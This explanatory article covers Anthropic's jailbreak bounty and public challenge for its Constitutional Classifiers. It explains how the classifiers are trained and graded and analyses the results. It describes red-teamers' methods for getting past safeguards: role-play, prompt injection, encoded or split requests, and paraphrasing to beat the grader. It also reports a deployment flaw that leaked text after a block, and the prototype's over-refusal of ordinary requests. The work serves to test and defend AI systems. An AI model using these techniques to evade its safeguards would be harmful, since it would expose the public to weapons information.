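# Anthropic's 2024 jailbreak bounty and February 2025 public challenge for Constitutional Classifiers

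## Universal jailbreaks and the classifiers built to stop them

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic paid invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak of its language model Claude, which was protected by Constitutional Classifiers, and nobody found one. A universal jailbreak here meant a single prompting strategy that would make the model answer a whole list of questions about weapons of mass destruction. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack an online version of the defence that needed less compute and refused fewer requests. Four entrants passed all eight levels on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

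Anthropic reported both results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that it published on 3 February and kept updating until 18 February. The defence consists of two extra language models, called Constitutional Classifiers. One checks what the user types, the other checks what Claude writes in reply, and either can block the exchange. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, give a longer technical account in a paper also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic built the defence, set the questions and graded the answers, so its own documents are the main evidence about both rounds.

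### What makes a jailbreak universal

AI companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests. Claude, for instance, should decline to help anyone produce a biological or chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give output that its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks use very long prompts, and others change the style of the request, for example with odd capitalisation. Researchers described attacks of this general kind more than ten years ago, and Anthropic wrote in February 2025 that it knew of no deep-learning model in production that fully resisted them.

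A jailbreak can work on one question and fail on the next. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak "universal" only if it is a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed and specific harmful information. Someone with such a jailbreak can, in effect, use the model without safeguards.

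Anthropic's wording for what makes a jailbreak universal has varied. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which announced the first bounty in August 2024, Anthropic described a vulnerability that works "across a wide range of topics" and said it would count a jailbreak as universal if it got answers to a set number of harmful questions. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on a majority of the target queries in a domain. None of these definitions specifies how large the majority must be. In practice, each round had a short list of questions, ten in 2024 and eight in February 2025, and Anthropic asked for detailed answers to all of them. That is stricter than the definition, because a strategy that got answers to nine of ten questions would cover the vast majority of the list but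 not win the prize.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a universal jailbreak can help a person without expert training do something that normally requires it, while a narrow one mostly can't. A complex technical process raises many separate questions, and this person needs help with nearly all of them. General knowledge isn't enough, because carrying out a procedure takes correct and specific instructions. The person also can't check scientific claims, so answers that are right only some of the time are dangerous to rely on.

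The same paper includes a deliberately crude model of this effect, in which a project takes a fixed number of steps and fails if any step fails. At each step, the attacker has a 95% chance of success if the model's answer is as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50% if it has half the detail, and 5% otherwise. With full answers throughout, a 50-step project succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95 to the power of 50). If ten of the fifty answers drop to half detail, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 8,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that real steps are not independent and that a person who goes wrong can ask again, so the exact figures are not reliable. Even so, in a long project, patchy help is much less useful than its share of good answers would suggest.

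All of this assumes that the chain is long and that the attacker keeps returning to the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the company expects serious misuse to take dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. Anthropic concedes that this might be wrong, because a non-expert could perhaps get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out alone. It rates its protection as lower against threats that need only a little guidance. If short sessions turned out to be enough to cause harm, a jailbreak that worked on two or three well-chosen questions would be more serious than these definitions allow.

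### Why Anthropic needed such a defence

Anthropic was motivated partly by its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version in effect from 15 October 2024, describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy sorts these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2, the baseline for every Claude model until May 2025, includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, the company requires the next level, ASL-3, once a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to create or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic may release a model past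 that threshold only with ASL-3 safeguards in place, and it kept this rule in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025.

Refusal training alone was not enough. The Safeguards Report later said that when Anthropic made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". Anthropic would therefore have had to hold back any future Claude model that crossed the threshold until someone found a better defence. In its February 2025 post, Anthropic said it hoped the classifiers would be that defence.

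ASL-3 has a security half, which covers theft of the model, and a deployment half, which covers misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes the deployment standard, which requires safeguards that make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". One of the standard's seven criteria is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic must show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. According to a footnote, the criterion sets no number of hours and no pass mark.

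Anthropic reads the standard qualitatively, as a duty to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them, but acknowledges that a reader could take it more strictly, for instance as a demand for safeguards that always work. A single universal jailbreak would be a failure under the strict reading, while under Anthropic's the judgment depends on how much work the jailbreak took and how soon the company could fix the vulnerability.

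The first model released under ASL-3 was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the extra protection and applied it as a precaution. The announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, says the deployment measures are not meant to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. According to Anthropic's version list, version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was in force during the February 2025 public challenge, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

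### From a written constitution to training data

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here "block" and "allow". An alternative is to train Claude itself to refuse more firmly. Sharma and colleagues first tried a version of this, fine-tuning a model on attacks that had worked, but what it learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Developers can also update separate classifiers without retraining the model they guard. The model's own refusal training stays in place as another layer of defense.

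The process starts with a constitution, a document in plain English that lists the kinds of content a classifier should block and the kinds it should let through. In the blog post's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The constitution printed in the paper covers chemical weapons. Its harmful categories are broad activities, such as acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Its list of harmless categories is much longer and more varied. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as household cleaners and school laboratory work, topics unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice, and requests that are plainly bad but don't involve chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money. A classifier trained on this constitution should let these last requests through and leave Claude to refuse them.

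Sharma and colleagues found that adding data generated from the harmless half of the constitution to a fixed pool of benign training examples improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%. They explain that harmless examples close to the boundary teach the classifier where the boundary is. A classifier that draws the boundary less precisely has to let more attacks through to keep its refusals of innocent requests within a given limit.

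A helpful-only model, trained to help but not to refuse, then writes prompts across all the categories of the constitution, with both harmful and harmless answers to each. Even this model occasionally refuses, so another language model filters out the refusals. The developers don't have to collect real attacks by hand, and if a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

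Raw examples of this sort are too straightforward, since attackers seldom ask their questions directly. The developers therefore alter the examples without changing their meaning. They translate them into other languages, paraphrase them, vary the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes.

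Automated red-teaming supplies more training data. The researchers give a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and have it write new attacks. For long attacks that unfold over several turns, the model first outlines the conversation, then fills in the outline. Many of the generated attacks got a harmful-looking reply that did not answer the original question, and training on those made the classifiers worse, so the researchers kept only attacks whose result overlapped sufficiently with a helpful-only model's direct answer. They could also balance the attacks with a nearly equal number of innocent questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and innocent questions generally made up less than 2% of the training samples. The prototype that red-teamers attacked in 2024 was trained with this data. The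 chemical-weapons classifiers built afterwards were not, because the innocent questions were too close to the harmful categories and added noise to the data.

Outside contractors supplied the last component, a pool of ordinary harmless queries. Anthropic did not use its customers' conversations for this.

The developers then fine-tune two language models, continuing the training of existing models on the new examples. The input classifier receives only the prompt, placed in a template that explains the task and ends partway through a sentence. The model completes the sentence with a verdict of harmful or not harmful, so classification becomes a matter of predicting the next bit of text, as language models already do. The output classifier receives only the answer and uses a value head, a small added layer that converts the model's internal state into a number. In side-by-side tests, the template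 method was more accurate for both jobs, though by less for outputs. Sharma and colleagues kept the value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler to build.

The output classifier does not receive the prompt, so it may miss a harmful answer written in a private code that the prompt defined. Sharma and colleagues addressed this by training the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up such a code. Exchange classifiers, which evaluate the answer together with its prompt, came later.

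### Stopping an answer while it streams

Chat models produce text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and users see the tokens as they come. After every token, the output classifier takes the answer so far and estimates the probability that the whole answer, once complete, will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, generation stops. A classifier that waited for the complete answer would delay the response, and one that judged each token by itself would lack the context needed to recognize harm.

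Training works by pushing down a number called the loss. Take an answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ and a label y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and write pₖ for the classifier's estimate after token k. The loss that Sharma and colleagues use is then

loss = λ · NTP(t₁, …, tₙ) + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, pₙ)

NTP is the ordinary next-token-prediction loss of a language model. It stabilises the model while it learns its new task, and λ sets the weight of this term. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln p for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it is large when the estimate is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right. The sum runs over every prefix of the answer, so a wrong estimate at any token adds to the loss.

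There are two natural candidates for pₖ. One is the value head's score at token k, taken directly. The other is the running maximum, the highest score so far. The running maximum is closer to how the classifier operates in use, since a stopped answer stays stopped and a later, lower score can't bring it back. It is harder to train with, though, because only the highest-scoring token sends a corrective signal and learning can become unstable. So the developers blend the two:

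pₖ = (1 − ω) · (score at token k) + ω · (highest score so far)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Once ω reaches 1, the classifier trains on the running maximum alone.

An invented example shows what the change does. Two answers consist of five pieces each, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 4 | Piece 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
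| Harmless answer: score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Harmless answer: highest so far | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Harmful answer: score | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Harmful answer: highest so far | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The harmless answer's score spikes at the third piece, perhaps because a chemical's name comes up, but it stays below 0.5 and the user receives the complete answer. The harmful answer crosses the threshold at the fourth piece and stops there. The classifier processes its fifth piece only in training, which uses whole answers. The cross-entropy terms for the harmless answer add up to 0.61 with direct scores but 1.18 with the running maximum, which counts the spike at the third piece again at the fourth and fifth. The running maximum therefore penalizes false alarms much more heavily, which makes sense when one false alarm is enough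 to cut off an innocent user.

The same sums show a weakness, because about 6.0 of the harmful answer's direct-score total of about 8.3 comes from the first two pieces, which may well contain nothing objectionable. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers that share a harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. In training, the opening is labelled 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so plain cross-entropy pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when it should be near zero. Their remedy is a loss that gives such openings almost no weight, used in the 2026 classifiers, which need less compute.

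An output classifier can correctly flag an answer but block it only after the dangerous part has appeared on the screen. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with the classifiers they built after the 2024 bounty. They took 10,000 answers that jailbreaks had produced and cut off each blocked answer at the token where the output classifier would have stopped it. A language model then compared the remaining text with a helpful-only answer. The truncated text was still harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. This figure is an estimate because the judge was a language model, but late blocking seems to have been a minor problem.

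### Where to set the threshold

The threshold of 0.5 in the example was arbitrary, but the choice matters a good deal. If 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests pass through a classifier, a threshold of 0.5 might miss 10 of the attacks and refuse 8 of the harmless requests. A threshold of 0.3 might miss only 4 attacks but refuse 60 harmless requests, while a threshold of 0.8 might miss 35 and refuse 1. These numbers are made up, but for any given classifier, a threshold that misses fewer attacks will refuse at least as many harmless requests. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires changing the classifier itself, for example by using better training data or a larger model.

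Harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks in real traffic, so even a low false positive rate blocks many legitimate requests. If ten conversations in a million are attacks, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest blocks about 5,000 harmless conversations to stop at most ten attacks. That many wrongful blocks will quickly become a problem for an operator who sells access to a model.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of their later classifiers by trying combinations of an input threshold and an output threshold and choosing the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the whole system could refuse at most 5% of single-turn queries and raise the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations by at most half a percentage point. On OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, it could raise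 the refusal rate by at most five percentage points.

Any claim about robustness needs to be reported with a refusal rate. The 2024 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, while the classifiers that followed added 0.38 percentage points to Claude's existing refusal rate. These figures can't be compared directly because the first is a total and the second is an increase. Sources on this subject use both kinds.

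### Grading an answer by rubric

It can be hard to tell whether an attack has worked, because a model may answer a forbidden question at length without saying anything useful. Anthropic addresses this with rubric grading, which compares the answer with what an unguarded model would have written.

For each question, the researchers draw five answers from a helpful-only model. A language model lists the key phrases in each answer, grouped by topic, then merges the five lists into one rubric of recurring points. A typical answer contains between 8 and 18 topics. No single answer covers the whole rubric, and most helpful-only answers cover about two thirds of it. Their average score, which the paper calls α, is the baseline for judging attacks. To grade an attack, another language model decodes the answer into plain English if needed, then counts how many of the rubric's topics it covers. Refusals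 are scored as harmless.

A harmless question, such as how to bake a sourdough loaf, can show how the grading worked. The merged rubric might have twelve topics, including the ratio of water to flour, the hours of fermentation, the oven temperature, steam, and the cut across the top of the loaf. If five helpful-only answers covered 7, 8, 8, 9 and 8 of the twelve, α would be 8. In the 2024 bounty, an answer counted as jailbroken if it scored at least half of α, which here means four topics. "Mix flour, water and starter, let it rise, then bake" would score zero because it contains no specifics. An answer with the right fermentation time, oven temperature, steam and cut would score four and pass, even if it left out the salt.

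The method therefore measures how much a response overlaps with a good answer, which is not quite the same as how useful the response would be to someone trying to follow it. Sharma and colleagues report that rubrics sometimes fail to separate general information from specific, actionable instructions. The pass mark has also differed between tests. Besides the half-detail threshold, the 2024 analysis used a stricter one that required detail similar to a helpful-only answer. The automated tests of the later classifiers used a lower threshold, a quarter of α with a minimum of two topics, and finally checked that the answer addressed the original question. Anthropic set a separate passing score for each question in the public challenge. The passing scores in the Safeguards Report work out at 42% to 91% of the helpful-only average, so the standard for passing varied between levels.

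### The rounds

The table lists the rounds in order. For the 2024 bounty, Anthropic took applications until 16 August and worked with HackerOne, which runs bug bounties. The May 2025 entries are based on Anthropic's account of the ASL-3 launch, and the last three rows are based on Cunningham and colleagues. A bounty for jailbreaks in a different domain, cybersecurity, came in 2026.

| Date | Round | Attackers | Guarded model | Questions |
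|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, over two months | Bounty on the prototype | Invited red-teamers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten, on CBRN weapons |
| 3–10 February 2025 | Public demo | Anyone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Before the ASL-3 launch of May 2025 | Bounty on the ASL-3 classifiers | Invited red-teamers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Matched to Anthropic's threat model |
| From May 2025 | Continuing bounty on the deployed classifiers | Invited red-teamers | Claude Opus 4 | Matched to Anthropic's threat model |
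| Published January 2026 | Separate input and output classifiers against an exchange classifier | Bounty red-teamers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 | Eight, on CBRN weapons |
| Published January 2026 | Two-stage system | Bounty red-teamers | Claude Opus 4 | A revised set, on CBRN weapons |
| Published January 2026 | Production-grade system | Bounty red-teamers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Eight, on CBRN weapons |

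## The 2024 invitation-only bounty

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report faults in its systems. Anthropic already ran a private bounty with HackerOne on the safety of its released models. In August 2024 it extended the program to a defence it had not yet deployed and offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain. The announcement gave CBRN weapons and cybersecurity as examples, but the round that followed covered only CBRN weapons.

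Bounties for jailbreaks were unusual at the time. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that many developers' programmes specifically excluded them, and that people in the field broadly accepted that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent. A company that paid for any jailbreak would have been paying for something already known to exist. Anthropic therefore accepted only flaws that worked repeatedly and produced a variety of bad outputs. Axios explained that getting a model to reveal credit card details once, in a way nobody could repeat, would not qualify. The focus on universal jailbreaks, which later drew criticism, was part of the rules from the start.

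### Who took part, and what they attacked

About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. The application form asked about jailbreaking experience and included open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the highest scorers. It recruited six more people in other ways. The group included academic researchers, contractors who test language models for a living and some motivated beginners. Most had tried to jailbreak models before, and a fair number described themselves as full-time bounty hunters.

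Sharma and colleagues count 183 people, fewer than half of those invited, as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. A person could meet both criteria in one sitting, so the 183 may include some who gave up quickly.

Participants tried to jailbreak the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype classifiers. Anthropic had fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the system expensive to run. It had also set their thresholds to prioritize robustness, and the guarded model refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Alex Robey, a participant who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, said the system would often refuse basic, innocent questions about biology and chemistry (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 2025,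 reprinted from MIT Technology Review).

Sharma and colleagues call this refusal rate impractically high. The red-teamers were attacking a system too strict for Anthropic to have sold to the public. This matters for every result of the round, because a classifier that blocks so much ordinary conversation will stop some attacks merely for mentioning chemistry or biology.

### Rules and payment

Participants received ten questions about CBRN weapons, along with a description of how the system was built. They could use any technique. Anthropic offered the full $15,000 for a report in which one strategy got answers to all ten questions, and scaled the payment down for reports with fewer answers. An answer counted if it met the half-detail threshold.

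HackerOne's staff used Claude to grade the submissions. If an answer was encoded or otherwise disguised, Anthropic also asked for a plain version that the grader could read. Participants also had to include their message IDs. When a report passed on at least two questions, Anthropic looked up the original exchanges and ran the grading again, which kept people from submitting answers that the model had never written.

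For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once. Before the second attempt, they learned which answers had passed, but not by how much. Sharma and colleagues consider this generous, because real attackers have no grader to check their answers. Participants also had a description of the system's design, which an ordinary attacker might lack. But one retry per report is not much for someone refining an attack by trial and error.

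Anthropic paid out a total of $95,000, including almost $3,000 for survey responses. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, so people could earn money without a universal jailbreak. Some journalists missed this. Parisi (2025), for example, wrote in *Anthropic Will Award Cash for Jailbreaking AI Defense System* that none of the participants had claimed an award. The total comes to about $20 an hour, based on Anthropic's average estimate of the hours worked. That is modest for experienced security researchers, though presumably a few people earned most of the money.

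### How Anthropic estimated the hours

Anthropic describes the round as "over 3,000 hours" of red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from logs of when each person sent a query. They divided time into windows of equal length, counted a person as working throughout any window in which that person sent at least one query, and added up the time across all participants.

The result depends on the window length. Suppose someone sends queries at 10:02, 10:07, 10:20 and 11:45. With 15-minute windows starting on the hour, three windows contain a query, so the person gets credit for 45 minutes. With 30-minute windows, two contain a query, so the person gets credit for an hour. Longer windows count more of the time people spend thinking between queries, but also more idle time.

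To choose a window length, Sharma and colleagues asked participants during the programme how many hours they had worked. They paid $50 for a response and made clear that the payment did not depend on the number given. They then picked the length that brought the log-based estimate for the 69 respondents as close as possible to the hours they had reported. Applied to the whole programme, this length gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. "Over 3,000" is therefore the bottom of the interval, rounded down.

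The interval is wide because Sharma and colleagues found that a standard bootstrap interval would have been much too narrow. They first repeatedly drew new random samples from the 69 responses and looked at how much the estimate changed. To test the resulting intervals, they split the respondents into a group of 45 and a group of 24, fitted the window length on the larger group, and predicted the total hours of the smaller one. They repeated this with 1,000 different splits. To cover the reported total in 90% of cases, an interval had to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap estimates, whereas a standard 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th.

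This procedure deals with random error, but it can't correct for people who overstate their hours. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may have pushed the estimate up. People who answer surveys may also have different work patterns from those who don't. Automated queries seem to have been a smaller problem. When the researchers excluded queries sent much faster than anyone could by hand, the mean estimate changed by less than 150 hours.

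If the 183 active participants did all of the work, the mean estimate comes to about 26 hours each over two months. That is enough time to try many approaches, but less than one working week.

### What the reports achieved

Participants submitted 113 reports. HackerOne's reviewers marked 17 as not applicable. Sharma and colleagues removed another nine that attacked the wrong domain and two that later submissions had replaced, which left 85 for the detailed analysis.

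The participants tried most of the known types of attack. Some led the model towards a harmful question over many turns, and others used role-play, prompt injection or well-known jailbreak templates. They encoded text, put it inside images or split a harmful task into parts that looked harmless. Some used other language models to help write the attacks.

No report contained answers to all ten questions with half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers, though nine had more than six answers at that level. Under the stricter standard of full detail, no report had more than five. Real attackers can combine several jailbreaks, so Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's reports. Even then, no participant had more than six fully detailed answers.

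Nine reports contained answers from Claude to more than five of the ten questions at half detail, the standard on which Anthropic based its payments. SecurityInfoWatch states that nobody got Claude to answer more than five, which is true only of single reports at full detail.

The questions varied widely in difficulty. At half detail, more than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one to the hardest. Sharma and colleagues pooled results within each person's reports but not across people. Together, the 85 reports contained a passing answer to all ten questions. Such a collection is not a universal jailbreak, since it takes many strategies and a good deal of work to assemble. But jailbreakers share their methods, and an attacker who collects other people's work may get further than the best individual in this round.

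One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found that it had set up the service incorrectly, so participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly a hundred words) of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it as harmful. Sharma and colleagues do not count this report as a universal jailbreak, because the classifier had detected the harmful content and the software around it had failed to stop the text in time.

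That is a fair way to judge the classifiers, but it makes the result narrower than it sounds. It makes no difference to an attacker which component failed. Anthropic's complete deployed system let through harmful text that it was supposed to stop, and a paid outsider exposed the fault. Sharma and colleagues themselves conclude that developers should test the deployment software along with the classifiers.

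### What the zero means

According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading, using two methods. One was to paraphrase a question, replacing its dangerous terms with harmless or vaguer ones so that the input classifier let it through. The other was to get long answers, since a longer answer is likely to touch on more of the rubric's points by chance.

Under the sourdough rubric described earlier, for example, a long general essay on baking could earn four points and pass by mentioning a fermentation time, an oven temperature, steam and a cut across the top of the loaf, even if it never explained how to make sourdough. The bounty's grading did not yet include the final check on whether an answer addressed the original question, so a general essay had a better chance of passing.

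Sharma and colleagues show two submissions of this kind alongside a helpful-only answer to the same question. The submissions scored 5 and 8 points out of 12, and the helpful-only answer scored 10. After reading them, the researchers judged both submissions less useful for the harmful purpose than the scores suggest, because they described general techniques without the details the specific task requires. If most of the passing answers were like this, the nine strongest reports contained less harmful information than their scores suggest.

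Sharma and colleagues write that they found "many cases" like this when they reviewed the reports by hand, but they give no count. They were also judging a defence they had built. They concede that the rubrics could err in both directions, so some answers that failed may have contained something useful.

The prompts that the red-teamers sent during the programme provide some further evidence. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of them against several versions of the model and graded the answers at the half-detail threshold.

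| Version of the model | Share of prompts with a passing answer |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Model with ordinary refusal training | About 14% |
| With the input classifier added | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers clearly provided most of the protection, and refusal training by itself provided very little. In the first row, a model with no training to refuse gave a passing answer to only about one prompt in six. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards, so the questions often no longer asked for the harmful information.

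This supports Anthropic's interpretation that the classifiers forced attackers to give up much of what they wanted. Sharma and colleagues also note that the successful reports did not include some famous universal jailbreaks, which let the attacker ask a harmful question openly. They conclude that attackers target the weakest part of a system, and that the weakest part here was the grading.

The same fact also weakens the test. Participants were paid for rubric points, and many looked for ways to get them. Someone who wanted to build a weapon would have no use for a vague answer that happened to score well, so some unknown share of the estimated 4,720 hours went into beating a grader that no real attacker would face. The round is good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but it is much less useful as a measure of how long a determined attacker would need.

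Paying for answers at half detail causes a related problem. Once an answer passed, the red-teamer gained nothing by making it more complete, and the feedback did not show how far above the threshold it was. No report answered more than five questions at full detail, but nobody was paid to reach that level. Sharma and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and say that participants might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. The finding that no report answered all ten questions at half detail is more reliable, since participants did have a reason to try for that.

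The count of zero universal jailbreaks also depends on a strict standard. If half the detail is enough for a jailbreak to "work", all nine of the strongest reports from 2024 would count as universal under the majority rule that Cunningham and colleagues used in 2026. They would probably not meet Sharma and colleagues' stricter definition.

### The objection about partial jailbreaks

On 3 February 2025, the day Anthropic published its results, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that Anthropic's goal disappointed him. He would have thought that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the ten questions also showed worrying gaps in the protection.

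Anthropic paid for partial jailbreaks and reported how many questions they answered, but its headline claim concerned only universal ones. The reason given in the paper Willison was discussing is that a non-expert who gets help with only some steps of a long process is still stuck at the others.

In the article that SecurityInfoWatch reprinted, Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, said that some jailbreaks get a tiny bit of harmful material out of a model, and perhaps make it swear, while others turn the safety mechanisms off completely. He added that Anthropic did not consider the system bulletproof. He focused on how much effort an attack takes, because requiring enough effort deters a lot of people.

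Sharma compares two very different kinds of jailbreak, and the reports Willison had in mind fall between them. A strategy that gets half-detailed answers to seven of ten questions about weapons is much more serious than one that makes a chatbot swear. Whether it is serious enough to worry about depends on what the attacker still needs. A trained chemist who is missing one piece of information needs only one answer, as does a beginner who can find nearly everything else in a library. For either of them, a partial jailbreak could be as useful as a universal one if it works on the right question.

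The choice of questions matters for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues recommend that red-teaming use questions that an attacker would really need answered to gain new abilities. The average understates the strength of the defence if the attacker's obstacle is the question that only four reports answered, and overstates it if the obstacle is the question that more than 30 answered.

### A model of a fifty-step project

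Sharma and colleagues illustrate their argument with the many-step model introduced earlier, in which a full answer gives a 95% chance of success at each step and a half-detailed one gives 50%. Their best red-teamer got fully detailed answers from the guarded model to six of the ten questions, so they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. They consider this cautious because it treats every attacker as equal to the best participant and every answer as at least half-detailed.

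The average chance of success at one step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

With the unguarded model it is 0.95. Over 50 steps, the classifiers reduce the average chance of finishing the project by a factor of

(0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 36,000

In absolute terms, the chance falls from nearly 8% to about 1 in 470,000.

If an attacker instead gets exactly 30 full answers and 20 half-detailed ones, the average for a 60/40 split, each weaker answer cuts the chance of success by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Together, the 20 weaker answers cut it by a factor of 1.9^20, or about 380,000. This is ten times the first figure because, in the first calculation, the number of weak answers varies between attackers. An attacker who gets only 13 faces a reduction of about 4,200, and a few such attackers greatly raise the average chance of success. Sharma and colleagues drew random samples from their model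 and report a median reduction of about 100,000. They present it as an illustration and warn that their error bars are too narrow, because the error bars don't account for the model itself being wrong.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the number of steps. The table below uses the same assumptions, with the average of 0.77 per step.

| Steps for which the attacker needs the model | Chance of success, unguarded | Chance of success, guarded | Reduction |
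|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 3-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

The first column counts only the steps for which the attacker needs the model. Steps the attacker can do without help lower the chance of success equally in both cases, so they don't affect the reduction. In a 50-step project where the attacker needs help with only five steps, the classifiers make success about three times less likely. Willison's objection is strongest in cases like this. The "five orders of magnitude" that Sharma and colleagues mention applies only to an attacker who needs the model at every step.

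The model also assumes that the steps are independent, so a good answer at one step doesn't change the chance of a good answer at the next. The estimated reduction depends heavily on this. Suppose instead that 60% of attackers have a method that gets full answers at every step, and the other 40% get half-detailed answers throughout. A randomly chosen step still has a 60% chance of a full answer, but 60% of attackers now have the same chance of finishing the project as they would without classifiers. The average chance of finishing is then about 4.6%, a reduction of less than twofold instead of 36,000-fold.

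A method that gets full answers at every step is a universal jailbreak, so the independence assumption requires that no attacker has one. The bounty gives some support for this, because nobody found such a method. The model shows how much would be gained if the classifiers prevented universal jailbreaks, but it isn't additional evidence that they do.

Another kind of dependence has the opposite effect. In the bounty, some questions were much harder to get answered than others. If the same steps are hard for every attacker, luck matters less and the reduction moves towards the higher figure of 380,000. The ten questions were not the steps of a real project, so the results can't show which kind of dependence matters more.

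People who fail at a step can also ask again, and the effect can be large. Suppose the attacker notices each failure and may try every step a second time, with the same chance of success. A step with a half-detailed answer then succeeds 75% of the time instead of 50%, and the reduction over 50 steps drops to about 190-fold. With a third try it drops to about 13-fold, and the guarded attacker does about as well as an unguarded one who gets a single try. These assumptions are too generous to the attacker in most cases. If an answer leaves out an essential detail, repeating the step will probably fail for the same reason, and failed attempts at a real project take time and money and may attract attention.

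The other weak point is the assumed 50% chance of success with a half-detailed answer. Sharma and colleagues chose it as a rough approximation and did not measure how well people do with such answers. If the chance were 80%, the reduction over 50 steps would be about 26-fold. The padded and paraphrased submissions suggest that some half-detailed answers were nearly worthless. If that were true of half-detailed answers in general and the chance were 5%, the reduction would be about 22-billion-fold.

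## How the classifiers were rebuilt after the 2024 bounty

The prototype withstood the bounty but was impractical to deploy. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and each of its two classifiers was as large as the model it guarded. Anthropic says it then set out to reduce both over-refusal and the amount of compute required.

Sharma and colleagues used the new method to train two sets of classifiers. One enforced a constitution on CBRN weapons, as the prototype had. The other enforced a new, narrower constitution on chemical weapons. Nearly all the published results are for the second set.

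### The changes

To reduce refusals, the researchers first lengthened the constitution's list of allowed content. An appendix to the paper describes this change as "explicitly including" such a list, so the prototype's list may have been very short. Each new entry gave the classifier more examples of harmless text to learn from. In early experiments, the researchers found topics that one version refused too often, added them to the list and trained the next version, which produced fewer false positives.

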